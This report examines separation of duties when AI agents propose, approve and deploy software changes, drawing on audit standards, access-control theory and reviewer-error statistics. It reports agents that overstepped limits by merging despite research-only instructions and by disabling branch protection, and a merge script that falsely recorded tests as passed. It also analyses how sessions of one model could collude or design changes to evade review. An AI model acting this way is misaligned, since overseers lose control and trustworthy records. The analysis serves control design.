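# Separation of duties when one AI agent can propose, approve and deploy changes

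## What separation of duties is and how one agent comes to hold every role

Separation of duties, or segregation of duties, is the rule that no single party may complete every step of a sensitive action. One party proposes the action, another approves it, and often a third carries it out. The rule began in accounting, where it protects money and financial records, and software companies now apply it to changes in their code. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or submitting approvals. A company can easily end up with one agent that proposes, approves and deploys changes.

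### The division of duties in finance

The Center for Audit Quality is a US policy body for the auditors of public companies. Its *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes separation of duties as giving different parts of a process to different people, so that nobody controls conflicting parts. In its example, someone who can take stock from a supply room should not also keep the inventory records.

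US federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, tells managers to consider keeping authority, custody and accounting apart. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, describes four duties. Authorising is deciding that money may move. Custody is holding the money, cheques or goods. Recording is entering the transaction in the accounts. Reconciling is comparing those accounts with an outside record, usually a bank statement.

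Suppose a town owes a supplier for road salt. In the handbook's layout, a department manager approves the invoice, an accounts payable clerk processes the payment, management authorises the cheque, someone else in finance prints and posts it, and the treasury later checks the cleared cheques against the bank statement. Another employee maintains the vendor master file, which lists suppliers with their addresses and bank accounts. A payments clerk who also maintains that file can invent a supplier, attach a personal bank account and pay it, or redirect a real supplier's money to that account. If the clerk also reconciles the town's bank account, the theft becomes much easier to hide.

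Many small towns do not have that many people in finance. For them, the handbook recommends compensating controls, which are alternative safeguards for offices that cannot separate the duties. For example, an elected official might review the books, or two neighbouring towns might check each other's.

Banks use a simple form of separation of duties called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and a second, the checker, has to confirm it before it goes out. In a 2009 circular, *Two Tier checking in RTGS Transactions*, the Reserve Bank of India reminded every bank on the country's real-time settlement system for large payments that this arrangement was mandatory.

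### A software change from edit to deployment

Suppose a developer is fixing the code that calculates late fees on a loan. The developer edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that is reviewed before it joins the shared branch. A colleague reads the changes and either approves them or asks for more work. Automated tests run on the revision, which is one exact version of the code, identified by a digest that changes if the content does. Once the changes are approved and the test results are in, someone merges the pull request into the shared branch. Deployment then puts the merged code on the servers that customers use. The developer is the proposer and the colleague is the approver. The deployer was traditionally an operations engineer and is now often an automated pipeline.

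The approver's job has also moved, from people outside the team to colleagues who review the code. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, describes the older arrangement, in which a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team had to sign off. DORA's research found that this hurt delivery performance, and found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends separating duties through peer review instead. AWS's *Perform peer review for code changes*, from Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises that at least one other person approve every change before the merge, after which a pipeline with sufficient access deploys it. In a team that works this way, one colleague's approval may be the only check by a second person before a change is deployed.

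The platform that hosts the code can enforce that approval. On GitHub, administrators can set up branch protection, which blocks a merge until certain conditions are met. The conditions can include an approval and, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains, required checks such as automated tests. Administrators can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new code arrives after it, so that approval of one revision does not carry over to another. Deployment can separately require approval from named reviewers or a waiting period. But GitHub's *Deploying code* notes that a merge often triggers deployment, and where there are no further requirements, anyone who can merge can also deploy.

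Outside auditors look at these records too. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires the management of most US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and most of the large ones must also have an independent auditor examine those controls. A SOX audit covers software releases as part of IT general controls, the company-wide controls over system access, changes and operations. An auditor who relies on totals from an accounting program needs some assurance that nobody could alter the program unnoticed. A SOC 2 audit examines how a service company protects its customers' systems and data. Its change management criterion is that the company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way.

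### What the control takes for granted

Separation of duties works only if certain assumptions about the two parties hold. These usually held for human employees, so few people had reason to state them.

Payment systems and code platforms identify people by their logins, so "two people approved this" means in practice that two accounts did. The check works only if each account stands for a different person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a London financial-technology startup by its technical lead, argues that coding agents have undone this assumption for pull requests. The assumption could fail even without agents. The Reserve Bank of India reported in a circular that single officials had used smart cards meant for different officials to put through fraudulent payments, which the payment system would have recorded as having both a maker and a checker.

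The two parties also need different interests, and conspiring has to be difficult and risky for them. The Center for Audit Quality says that collusion between two people is less likely than misconduct by one. A clerk who wants to steal must find a willing colleague, reveal the plan, share the money and then trust that colleague for years. The Office of the Washington State Auditor observes that a reviewing colleague with no access to the cash can instead report a missing deposit without being suspected of taking it. GAO treats collusion as the reason the control can reduce fraud but never rule it out.

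Separation of duties also guards against honest mistakes, assuming the two parties make different ones. Here too, the Center for Audit Quality says only that two people are less likely to make the same error in accounting for a transaction. If a tired clerk types 91,000 for 19,000, a second clerk working from the original invoice will probably not make the same slip. But if both work from the same wrong invoice, or learned the same wrong rule in the same training course, they can both make the same error. These are called correlated errors, and they make the second check much less useful than the checker's general accuracy suggests.

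Last, neither party must be able to switch the control off. GAO uses the term "management override" for cases where someone with enough authority bypasses a control that binds everyone else. For computer systems, it asks agencies to divide responsibilities so that no individual controls all the critical stages of a process or can override the automated stages.

### Four ways an agent spans the roles

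The simplest case is a single session with broad permissions. A session is one running copy of an agent, with its own instructions and working memory. A session that can edit the vendor master file, enter payments and release them holds the combination of jobs that the Washington handbook advises against giving any one clerk. In software, the equivalent is a session with an administrator's credential, meaning a password, token or key that lets its holder act as a given account. Manji's own account could open pull requests, submit reviews, merge, and administer branch protection, and the agents worked through it. Those rights are ordinary for a technical lead, but they let a session take a change from pull request to merge by itself if the rules exempt administrators or if the session relaxes the rules first. Separation of duties assumes at least two parties with separate interests who make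 separate mistakes. Here there is only one, so a bad change can go through without collusion.

An obvious fix is to divide the work among several sessions of the same model, telling one to write and another to review. Vendors recommend similar designs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers, which favours multiple agents at compliance boundaries, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. The paper also quotes an objection from an industry analysis that a person cannot approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other."

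Separation of duties assumes that the two parties make different mistakes, and this is the assumption most plainly at risk when both are sessions of one model. The sessions share everything the model learned in training, so if it tends to misread a certain kind of contract, the reviewer may misread it just as the proposer did. Separate instructions and separate working memories could reduce the overlap, but experiments are needed to show by how much. Conspiring also becomes easier, because sessions often exchange messages as part of their ordinary work, and less risky, because neither has a salary or a career to lose. It is doubtful that they have different interests in any useful sense, since telling a session to act as a strict reviewer gives it a role but doesn't change the underlying model. *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, lists both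 segregation-of-duties challenges and cascading errors, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, among the risks of linking agents together.

Agents can also act through a person's login. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can often use whatever credentials are stored there, and if it submits an approval, the platform records it under the developer's name. This breaks the link between account and person, and it is hard to notice because the record looks the same as one from a working control, with a proposer, a different approver, a time and a revision. If the developer read the change and asked the agent to pass on a decision, the control has worked, but the developer may never have seen the change. At Manji's startup, agents submitted both kinds of approval through the lead's account, and afterwards nobody could tell them apart. Where no person looked and the agent's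 own review added little, the record shows two parties, but the separation had hardly any chance of stopping a bad change.

The last way an agent can come to hold every role is by editing the rules that restrict it. These rules are often stored in ordinary files and settings that the agent can edit with the tools it uses for its work. If it can do so without approval, it might be able to exempt all its later actions from approval too. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Each agent has a built-in permission mechanism that can show the user a proposed action and wait for approval. The platform's developers let agents edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval. They require it because a write to the agent's own configuration,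 or to the shell profile (a file of commands that runs when the user opens a terminal), could change what the agent has permission to do.

The same thing happens on code platforms. Agents at Manji's startup switched off branch protection for individual merges and then switched it back on, mostly during an emergency security repair that the company had logged. Separation of duties assumes that neither party can disable the control, and here that assumption failed. The failure affects more than one approval, because even a careful, independent human reviewer with a separate account cannot block a change if the proposer can set the number of required approvals to zero.

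The four ways can easily occur together. A session that borrows an administrator's login gets the broad permissions and control over the rules at once, and so does every other session on that login.

### Error and intent

Controls over financial reporting have always had to deal with both mistakes and fraud. The Center for Audit Quality lists arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules and intentional misstatement, which is fraud, as causes of misstatement. Controls on agents need a similar distinction, although "fraud" suggests more about an agent's state of mind than anyone can usually establish.

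One threat is an agent that makes a mistake while trying to do what its owner wants. At Manji's startup, agents ran a merge script that read a summary status instead of the specific test result, so it recorded four merges as having passed a test that none of them had passed.

The other threat is an agent that pursues a goal its owner would reject. Training may have given it that goal, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. A single act could often come from either threat. One of Manji's agents was told to do research, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The merges alone do not show whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded it.

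The distinction matters because protecting against each threat depends on different assumptions. To guard against error, the reviewer mainly needs to make different mistakes from the proposer. A second session of the same model may still help if it catches some of what the first missed. An erring agent also has no particular reason to turn off branch protection, though it may do so by accident or to get a stuck task moving.

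Separate interests, barriers to conspiracy and a control that nobody can switch off matter much more when an agent is pursuing its own goal than when it makes ordinary mistakes. Such an agent can choose when to act and who reviews its changes. It can spread a harmful change over several pull requests that each look harmless, or use an administrator's credential to skip the review. A reviewer who catches 19 out of 20 ordinary mistakes might catch a much smaller share of the changes an agent has designed to get past that reviewer, and that share can't be estimated from the catch rate for ordinary mistakes.

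## Theory: the conditions under which a second party adds protection

Computer scientists have written formal versions of separation of duties since the 1970s. They specify exactly which user may take which step, but mostly assume that two accounts represent two parties. The rest of the theory comes from statistics, on how much a second reviewer catches that the first missed, and from economics, on how hard it is for two parties to conspire.

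### From two keys to a record of who did what

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. They called this principle separation of privilege. Once the keys are held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. The added protection comes entirely from different parties holding the keys, and the lock can't check that they do.

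In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties one of the two main mechanisms in their model of commercial computer security. The other was the well-formed transaction, which lets users change records only through programs certified as correct. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), explain why the model needs both. Certified programs keep the records consistent with each other, but they can't check whether the goods arrived. So the company divides the operation among several people. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, the steps are placing the order, matching the invoice to the order, comparing the delivered goods with the invoice, and authorising payment. Whoever checks the goods supplies a fact that the person who placed the order could not have made up. On this account, a second party is useful partly because they check something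 independently of the proposer, which an approver who reads only the proposer's summary does not do.

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, attaches the rule to the item being processed. Each item carries a list of required steps and the role that may perform each one, and the list becomes a history as people complete the steps. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a cheque that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk issues. Once Tom has prepared the cheque and Dick has approved it, its record holds both names, so the system prevents Tom from issuing it but allows Harry to do so.

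Sandhu also asked what should happen when programs make the decisions. Some people argued that one program could then prepare, approve and issue payments, so long as its programmer did not run it in production. Sandhu disagreed, and wanted three programs, with no programmer able to modify all three. This point was slightly academic in 1990, but it is practical for a coding agent, which might be able to edit all three programs even if it never submits a payment.

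### Five variants on one change

Suppose Ana and Ben are handling the late-fee fix, which has three steps: propose, approve and deploy. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) collected other researchers' variants of the rule and added one of their own. The variants differ a good deal in what they allow Ana and Ben to do.

Under *static* separation, the company assigns roles in advance and nobody may hold two that conflict. If approving conflicts with proposing and deploying, Ana can propose and deploy, Ben can approve, and Ana can never approve anything, even other people's work. Simon and Zurko thought this too rigid for real organisations. Static separation fails if Ana also controls Ben's account, because the check only compares membership lists and each account is still on the right one.

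*Simple dynamic* separation allows Ana to belong to conflicting roles but not to use them at the same time. Ana can defeat this with a single account by proposing the fix, logging out, logging back in as an approver and approving it. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri conclude in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007) that such a rule does not enforce separation of duties. It only limits how much one login can do at any moment.

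Nash and Poland proposed *object-based* separation, in which Ana and Ben can each perform any step, but nobody can perform two steps on the same item. If Ana proposes the fix and Ben approves it, neither may deploy it. Nash and Poland had seen offices stall like this during lunch breaks, and they warned that if the rules stop work from continuing, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. If Ana had a second account, she could deploy the fix and the record would show three users, and with a third account she could do all three steps without Ben.

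*Operational* separation means that no one person holds all the permissions needed to complete a task. Ana might have permission to propose and deploy while Ben has permission to approve. But the definition also allows Ana to propose and approve while Ben deploys. If deploying only requires pressing a button, nobody but Ana has then judged the fix.

Simon and Zurko's own variant, *history-based* separation, lets Ana hold and use all three roles, provided that Ana does not complete every step of the same change. Ana and Ben can then finish the fix together. This variant leaves the same gap as the operational rule, so the company must also require that the proposer and the approver differ. Li and colleagues likewise use two rules in the purchasing example, requiring at least three users for the whole task and different users for ordering and paying. A second account defeats both the operational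 and the history-based rule, because neither account's permissions or history covers the whole task.

Li and colleagues also give the most exact definition. If a task needs *n* permissions, the policy holds when no group of *k* − 1 users has all *n* between them. With *k* = 2, no single user may hold all three permissions to propose, approve and deploy. That case is easy to check one user at a time. For larger groups the problem is coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They also describe a loophole in policies based only on current permissions. Bob places an order, an administrator replaces his right to order with the right to pay, and Bob pays for the order without ever having held both permissions at once. An agent whose permissions change between tasks could do the same.

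The definition would still work for agents if "user" meant whoever controls an account, but the system has no record of who controls each account. Simon and Zurko had this problem with Adage, their own authorisation system, which grouped each person's accounts together. They admitted that Adage could not guarantee it had found them all, and left administrators to ensure this by other means.

Some companies deliberately gave one person two identities. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, with several thousand units in use, that produced authentication codes for payment instructions. Every payment needed one officer from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, and separate managers chose the day's officers. For small branches, the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also serve as an officer, which gave that person two identities on the device. Nash and Poland supposed that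 nobody in a small office could misuse this unnoticed, which is reasonable for people who share a room but much less so for software.

Simon and Zurko also anticipated the agent that works through a person's login. They described a malicious program that approves an order under the approver's name without the approver's knowledge. They proposed making the approver confirm each approval through a channel that other software can't use, but added that too many confirmations push people towards tools that bypass the confirmations.

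### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Even with two separate parties, the second may catch little that the first missed. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share *p*₁ of faults and the second a share *p*₂. Let *M*₁ equal 1 when the first reviewer misses a fault and 0 otherwise, and define *M*₂ in the same way for the second. The product *M*₁*M*₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂ is that chance minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives:

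P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first reviewer lets through 100. The second catches 90 of those if *r* = 0, 45 if *r* = 0.5, and none if *r* = 1, which leaves 1%, 5.5% and 10% of the faulty changes undetected, respectively.

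A less accurate second reviewer can be the better choice if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults, a second who independently misses 30% lowers the joint miss rate to 3%. A second who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, lowers it to 5.5%.

Two reviewers who never talk to each other usually still make correlated errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the output. For each input, some share of all possible programmers would get it wrong. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the square of the average share plus the variance of the share across inputs, so failures are independent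 only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning works for reviewers. Suppose 90% of faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55% of them. Each reviewer still misses 10% of faults overall. But the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. The correlation arises because some faults are harder to see, even though the reviewers haven't copied each other or taken the same course.

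For systems that fail rarely, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of adding more of them. For one distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible, five programs voting together failed about a hundred times less often than one, while the independence assumption predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. They also found that extra programs can make a majority vote worse if there are inputs that more than half of the programmers would get wrong. The same could happen to a panel of agent sessions that votes on changes, but not if any single reviewer can block a change.

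Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation figure could describe shared failures, since their probability varies with the input. This variation matters most when an agent is trying to get a bad change through. In the example above, an agent that knows which faults are hard to catch can use only those, and about 30% of them then get past both reviewers, instead of 3.25%.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program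 first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

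One pair shows how little a reviewer can catch when failures overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 25, from Irvine, failed 97 times. They failed together on 94 tests, so if version 8 had been checking version 25's answers, it would have caught only three of the 97 errors. The correlation of about 0.53 is close to the highest value possible with such different failure rates, about 0.55, even though it sounds moderate. So *r* is best read alongside the two miss rates, or replaced with the share of the first reviewer's missed faults that the second one catches.

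The shared faults mostly came from gaps in understanding. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, and more than one forgot that 180 degrees counts as well as zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers when the computer rounds.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application and that other programs might behave differently. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the pair answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The larger limitation for this report is that the students were writing programs,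 not reviewing them. I still expect reviewers to share blind spots for the same reason, since a reviewer who doesn't know about the 180-degree case will not notice that it is missing.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one program now that language models have cut the cost of producing each version. Eckhardt and Lee modeled versions written by different programmers drawn at random from a whole population. Two sessions of one model come from a far narrower population, so their correlation is likely to be higher. Improving both reviewers on the same material may also help less than it seems to. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the Eckhardt and Lee model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether they become more alike as each becomes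 more reliable.

### What it costs to conspire

Unlike correlated errors, collusion requires cooperation between the two parties, and among people it is expensive. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an organisation with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who reports on the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker would rather hide, and can suppress it but not forge it. The worker can therefore offer to pay for the supervisor's silence. To prevent this, the owner has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay to stop it.

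In an invented example, a clerk could gain £20,000 from a false invoice, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing £80,000 in earnings and fines. Acting alone, the clerk expects to come out £12,000 ahead. If a colleague has to approve the invoice, that colleague faces the same £8,000 expected loss and also gives up a £2,000 reward for reporting the fraud. The bribe must then be at least £10,000, which leaves the clerk an expected £2,000. The colleague might also report the offer. Even a 5% chance of that costs the clerk £4,000 on average, which is more than the £2,000 left to gain.

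Most of these obstacles to collusion disappear between two copies of a model that have the same aim. The approver wants the payment to go through as much as the proposer does, so the proposer doesn't need to bribe it. Asking the approver to collude is also less risky if each copy can predict how the other will answer. Someone else could still discover the collusion, and the operator could shut both copies down or retrain them, but that deters an agent only if it would set back the agent's aims.

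All of this assumes that the copies share an aim, which running on the same model doesn't guarantee. A chess program that plays against itself uses identical code for White and Black, yet each side tries to win. Similarly, a session told to get a change merged and a session told to find faults in it may work against each other. Whether they share a bad aim also depends on where it came from. If an attacker planted it in a web page that only the proposer read, the reviewer has no reason to share it unless the proposer copies the planted text into the pull request. If training produced the aim, both sessions probably have it, but it could be an aim such as "finish my own task", which gives the reviewer no reason to help the proposer.

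Colluding also takes more than a shared aim, because the reviewer has to work out which changes to let through. The proposer could tell it in a message or a code comment, which an outside monitor might spot. Copies of the same model might also manage without a message, because each could choose a signal and expect the other to choose the same one. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular model does any of this. Until someone has established that it doesn't, a company that relies on two sessions to stop a determined agent is assuming that they won't collude, which the economics of human fraud can't support.

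### The kinds of split, and what a split has to do

A company can divide the roles in eight main ways, which are often combined. They are listed below by what each one separates, not by strength.

| Split | What it separates | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The names in the record | Everything else, including whoever controls both accounts |
| Instructions | The stated task, such as writing or reviewing | Working memory, model and credentials |
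| Session | Working memory and the material each copy has read | Training, blind spots and possibly aims |
| Model | Training, and with it some blind spots | Source documents, credentials and the difficulty of the fault |
| Credential | The actions each side is able to take | Model and aims |
| Enforcing program | The agent's judgement from the decision to allow an action | Whoever can edit the program or its rules |
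| Person | Interests, liability and experience | Evidence, if the person reads only the agent's account |
| Time | The approval from the moment it takes effect | Everything, if nobody looks during the delay |

Any split of duties must meet four conditions before the second party adds much protection. The first is distinct authority, which means the proposer has no way to use the approver's authority, whether by holding the credential, borrowing it or asking another session to use it. Separate accounts don't meet this condition if one agent can log in to both, but a proposer and approver running on the same model can meet it if their credentials are separate.

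The proposer must also have no power over the control. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why this takes more checking than people expect. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, can read a file, an administrator must check his access, then whether he can change the access list, then whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. Nash and Poland's payment device shortened this chain of checks physically. If anyone opened it, it erased its memory, including the keys it needed to produce valid codes.

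The approver needs independent evidence as well. For the late-fee fix, the approver could work out a few fees by hand from the loan contracts and compare them with the program's output. An approver who reads only the proposer's explanation and tests can be misled by a wrong assumption they share, however different the two parties are.

Finally, the approval has to apply to one exact object. Nash and Poland described a mechanism for this in 1990. Each item's label recorded who had performed each step. If someone later altered the data and undid an earlier check, the system replaced the checker's name with a "not yet executed" marker, and somebody had to repeat the check. For a software change, the approval can include the revision's digest, and the deploying program can refuse any revision whose digest differs.

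## What audit rules and security standards require, and what the fraud record shows

Most audit rules and security standards were written before AI agents could approve changes. Some require a second person, while others require only a separate role or a recorded approval. A company whose agents approve each other's changes can therefore violate one standard and comply with another.

### Rules for financial reporting

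Section 404 of SOX requires a yearly assessment of controls over financial reporting but does not mention separation of duties. The detail on that comes from the standard that auditors follow and the framework that management uses for its assessment. If one agent writes a change to the accounting software and another approves it, management has to judge whether the duties are separate enough.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its 2007 standard, *AS 2201*, tells them how to decide whether a company's controls work. The standard doesn't require companies to separate duties and has no rule for AI agents, but its wording assumes that people operate the controls. For instance, the auditor must check that "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it effectively.

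The PCAOB considers automated controls generally lower risk because they do not fail through human lapses, provided the company's IT general controls work. An auditor who tested an automated control in an earlier year can rely on it without repeating the tests if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are still effective. An approving agent does not fit well into either the human or the automated category. It is not a person with authority, and it is not a fixed calculation, since it can judge the same change differently on two occasions and its vendor can update the model.

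Management usually bases its assessment on the 2013 internal control framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Under the framework, management should separate incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, choose alternative controls. The framework refers to the work of directors, managers and other personnel, but has no rule on whether an approver must be human.

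*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (COSO, 2026) applies COSO's internal control framework to AI systems, including agents. It keeps the existing guidance on separation of duties and adds that configuring an AI system should be separate from approving or reviewing its outputs. Configuration includes prompts, confidence thresholds and the data sources the system uses. An agent that approves changes and can also edit its own instructions would break this rule.

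For changes to AI systems, COSO recommends independent validation, which can be "human or automated". A second agent could therefore validate the changes, though COSO does not define how independent the validator must be. It recommends more human checking as the risk rises and, where the impact is significant, favours keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision. An agent's approval might be acceptable for a change to the wording of an internal report, but it is much harder to defend for a change to code that calculates revenue.

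In one of COSO's examples, an agent matches transactions and posts them to the accounts by itself if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, a record of the evidence and a check of sampled postings afterwards. People no longer approve each transaction, but they still control the rule that determines which transactions they see.

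### Security standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that federal agencies must use. Control AC-5 in Revision 5 requires an organisation to document which duties of individuals need to be separated, and to set access permissions that support the separation. NIST's explanation of the control refers to dividing functions among different "individuals or roles". If an organisation's policy requires different people to write and approve code, two agents do not satisfy it. If the policy only requires different roles, AC-5 leaves open whether two agents are enough. The catalogue also has a stricter control, dual authorisation, which requires two authorised individuals to approve an action.

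In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on how to secure AI agents and, separately, on how organisations should identify and authorise them. Neither request set requirements.

Under SOC 2's access criterion, CC6.3, companies should consider segregation of duties, but the change management criterion, CC8.1, does not require review by a second person. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company itself has described. If those controls include approval of every change by an engineer other than the author, an agent's approval does not satisfy them. A company that has described only an independent review has more room to argue that a second agent is enough.

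PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1 requires them to separate development and test environments from production, and to divide roles and functions between the two so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Two agents with different permissions could satisfy this, because the requirement concerns roles. A separate requirement says that when code is reviewed manually, the reviewer must be an individual other than the author, and management must approve the change before release. A company might avoid that requirement by classifying an agent's review as automated.

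SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, has the strictest wording. At the highest level of its source requirements, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised, so if an agent wrote the change, two people have to review it.

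The table applies each text to a change that one agent writes and another approves, with no person reviewing it.

| Text | What it requires | Who must act | Is the rule met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX section 404 | A yearly assessment of controls over financial reporting | Management, and often an auditor | Silent |
| PCAOB audit standard | Tests of whether controls are well designed and work | Auditors, who assess the "person performing the control" | Silent on agents, though the wording assumes a person |
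| COSO framework (2013) | Separation of incompatible duties, or alternative controls | Management and other personnel | Silent |
| COSO guidance on generative AI | Separation of configuring from approving, and validation of AI changes | Roles; the validator can be human or automated | Can be met at low risk; higher risk calls for human review |
| NIST AC-5 | A documented list of duties to separate, with matching permissions | Individuals or roles | Silent, unless the organisation's own list requires different people |
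| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Authorised, tested and approved changes | The company | Can be met, unless the company has promised human review |
| PCI DSS, separation of environments | Different roles and functions for production | Roles | Can be met |
| PCI DSS, manual code review | Review by someone other than the author, and management approval | Individuals and management | Broken, if the company relies on manual review |
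| SLSA, highest source level | Agreement of two trusted persons | Humans | Broken |

Only the manual-review rule in PCI DSS and the SLSA requirement clearly prohibit one AI agent from proposing, approving and deploying a change, but a company can avoid the PCI DSS rule, and SLSA is voluntary. Under the other rules, whether this is allowed depends on the company's own policies and the auditor's judgement. Separate accounts are enough to satisfy some of these rules, even though two agents with separate accounts may still make the same mistakes or have the same aims.

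### How an auditor tests software changes

An auditor who tests change management first needs a list of the population, which is every change that reached production during the period. A list from the deployment system is better than a list of pull requests, because a change that skipped review may have no pull request. The auditor checks that the list is complete and picks a sample. For a control that operates many times a day, firms often test between 25 and 60 items.

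For each sampled change, the auditor asks for the original request, the test results, the approval and the deployment record. In the late-fee example, Ana's account should appear as the author and Ben's as the approver. The approval should come before deployment and apply to the revision that went live. The auditor can also compare these accounts with the list of employees who had permission to approve.

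The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are asking employees, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking employees is never enough by itself. Auditors also use walkthroughs, following one transaction from its origin to the financial records and questioning the employees involved at each important step.

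This ranking works less well if an agent approved the late-fee fix through Ben's account. An auditor who inspected the record would find it complete and correct, but might learn what happened by asking Ben what he checked. Repeating the review could reveal that the change was bad, but if the change was good, it would not reveal that nobody had looked at it. The auditor would need separate evidence of who or what was using the account.

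Sampling can find changes with no approval, and the chance of finding one depends on how common they are. If 5% of changes have no approval, a random sample of 25 has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of including at least one. If 1% have none, the chance is about 22%. But if every change has an approval and agents submitted all the approvals under employees' names, a sample of any size will contain no exceptions.

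According to COSO, a company relies on AI in a financial control if management approves a posting by looking only at the AI's output. The company should then keep a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on all or some of the items and documents the result, the company isn't relying on the AI in this sense and may need less evidence about it. The employee has checked the AI's work independently, which is also what makes a second party useful in Clark and Wilson's model.

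### When a gap becomes a material weakness

Under the PCAOB standard, a company has a control deficiency if the design or operation of a control does not allow its staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A company that lets one agent propose and approve changes to its accounting software may have a deficiency in design. If company policy requires an engineer's approval but an agent gives that approval through the engineer's account, the deficiency is in operation. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer lists absent or inadequate segregation of duties within a significant account or process as an example of a possible deficiency.

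A material weakness is more serious because it creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect in time a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. Even one material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls. A significant deficiency falls between the two and still deserves the attention of those overseeing financial reporting.

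Auditors judge the severity of a control weakness by what could go wrong, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. The PCAOB also doesn't accept the absence of misstatements as evidence that a control works. A company could not prove its approving agent effective just by showing that 10,000 approved changes had caused no known error. However, a control can fail occasionally and still count as effective.

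The accounting firm Schneider Downs explains that IT general controls, such as change management, do not directly prevent or detect misstatements. This makes a gap in change management harder to assess than a missing signature on a payment, because the auditor has to work out which figures depend on the software, how wrong they could become, and whether another control would catch the error.

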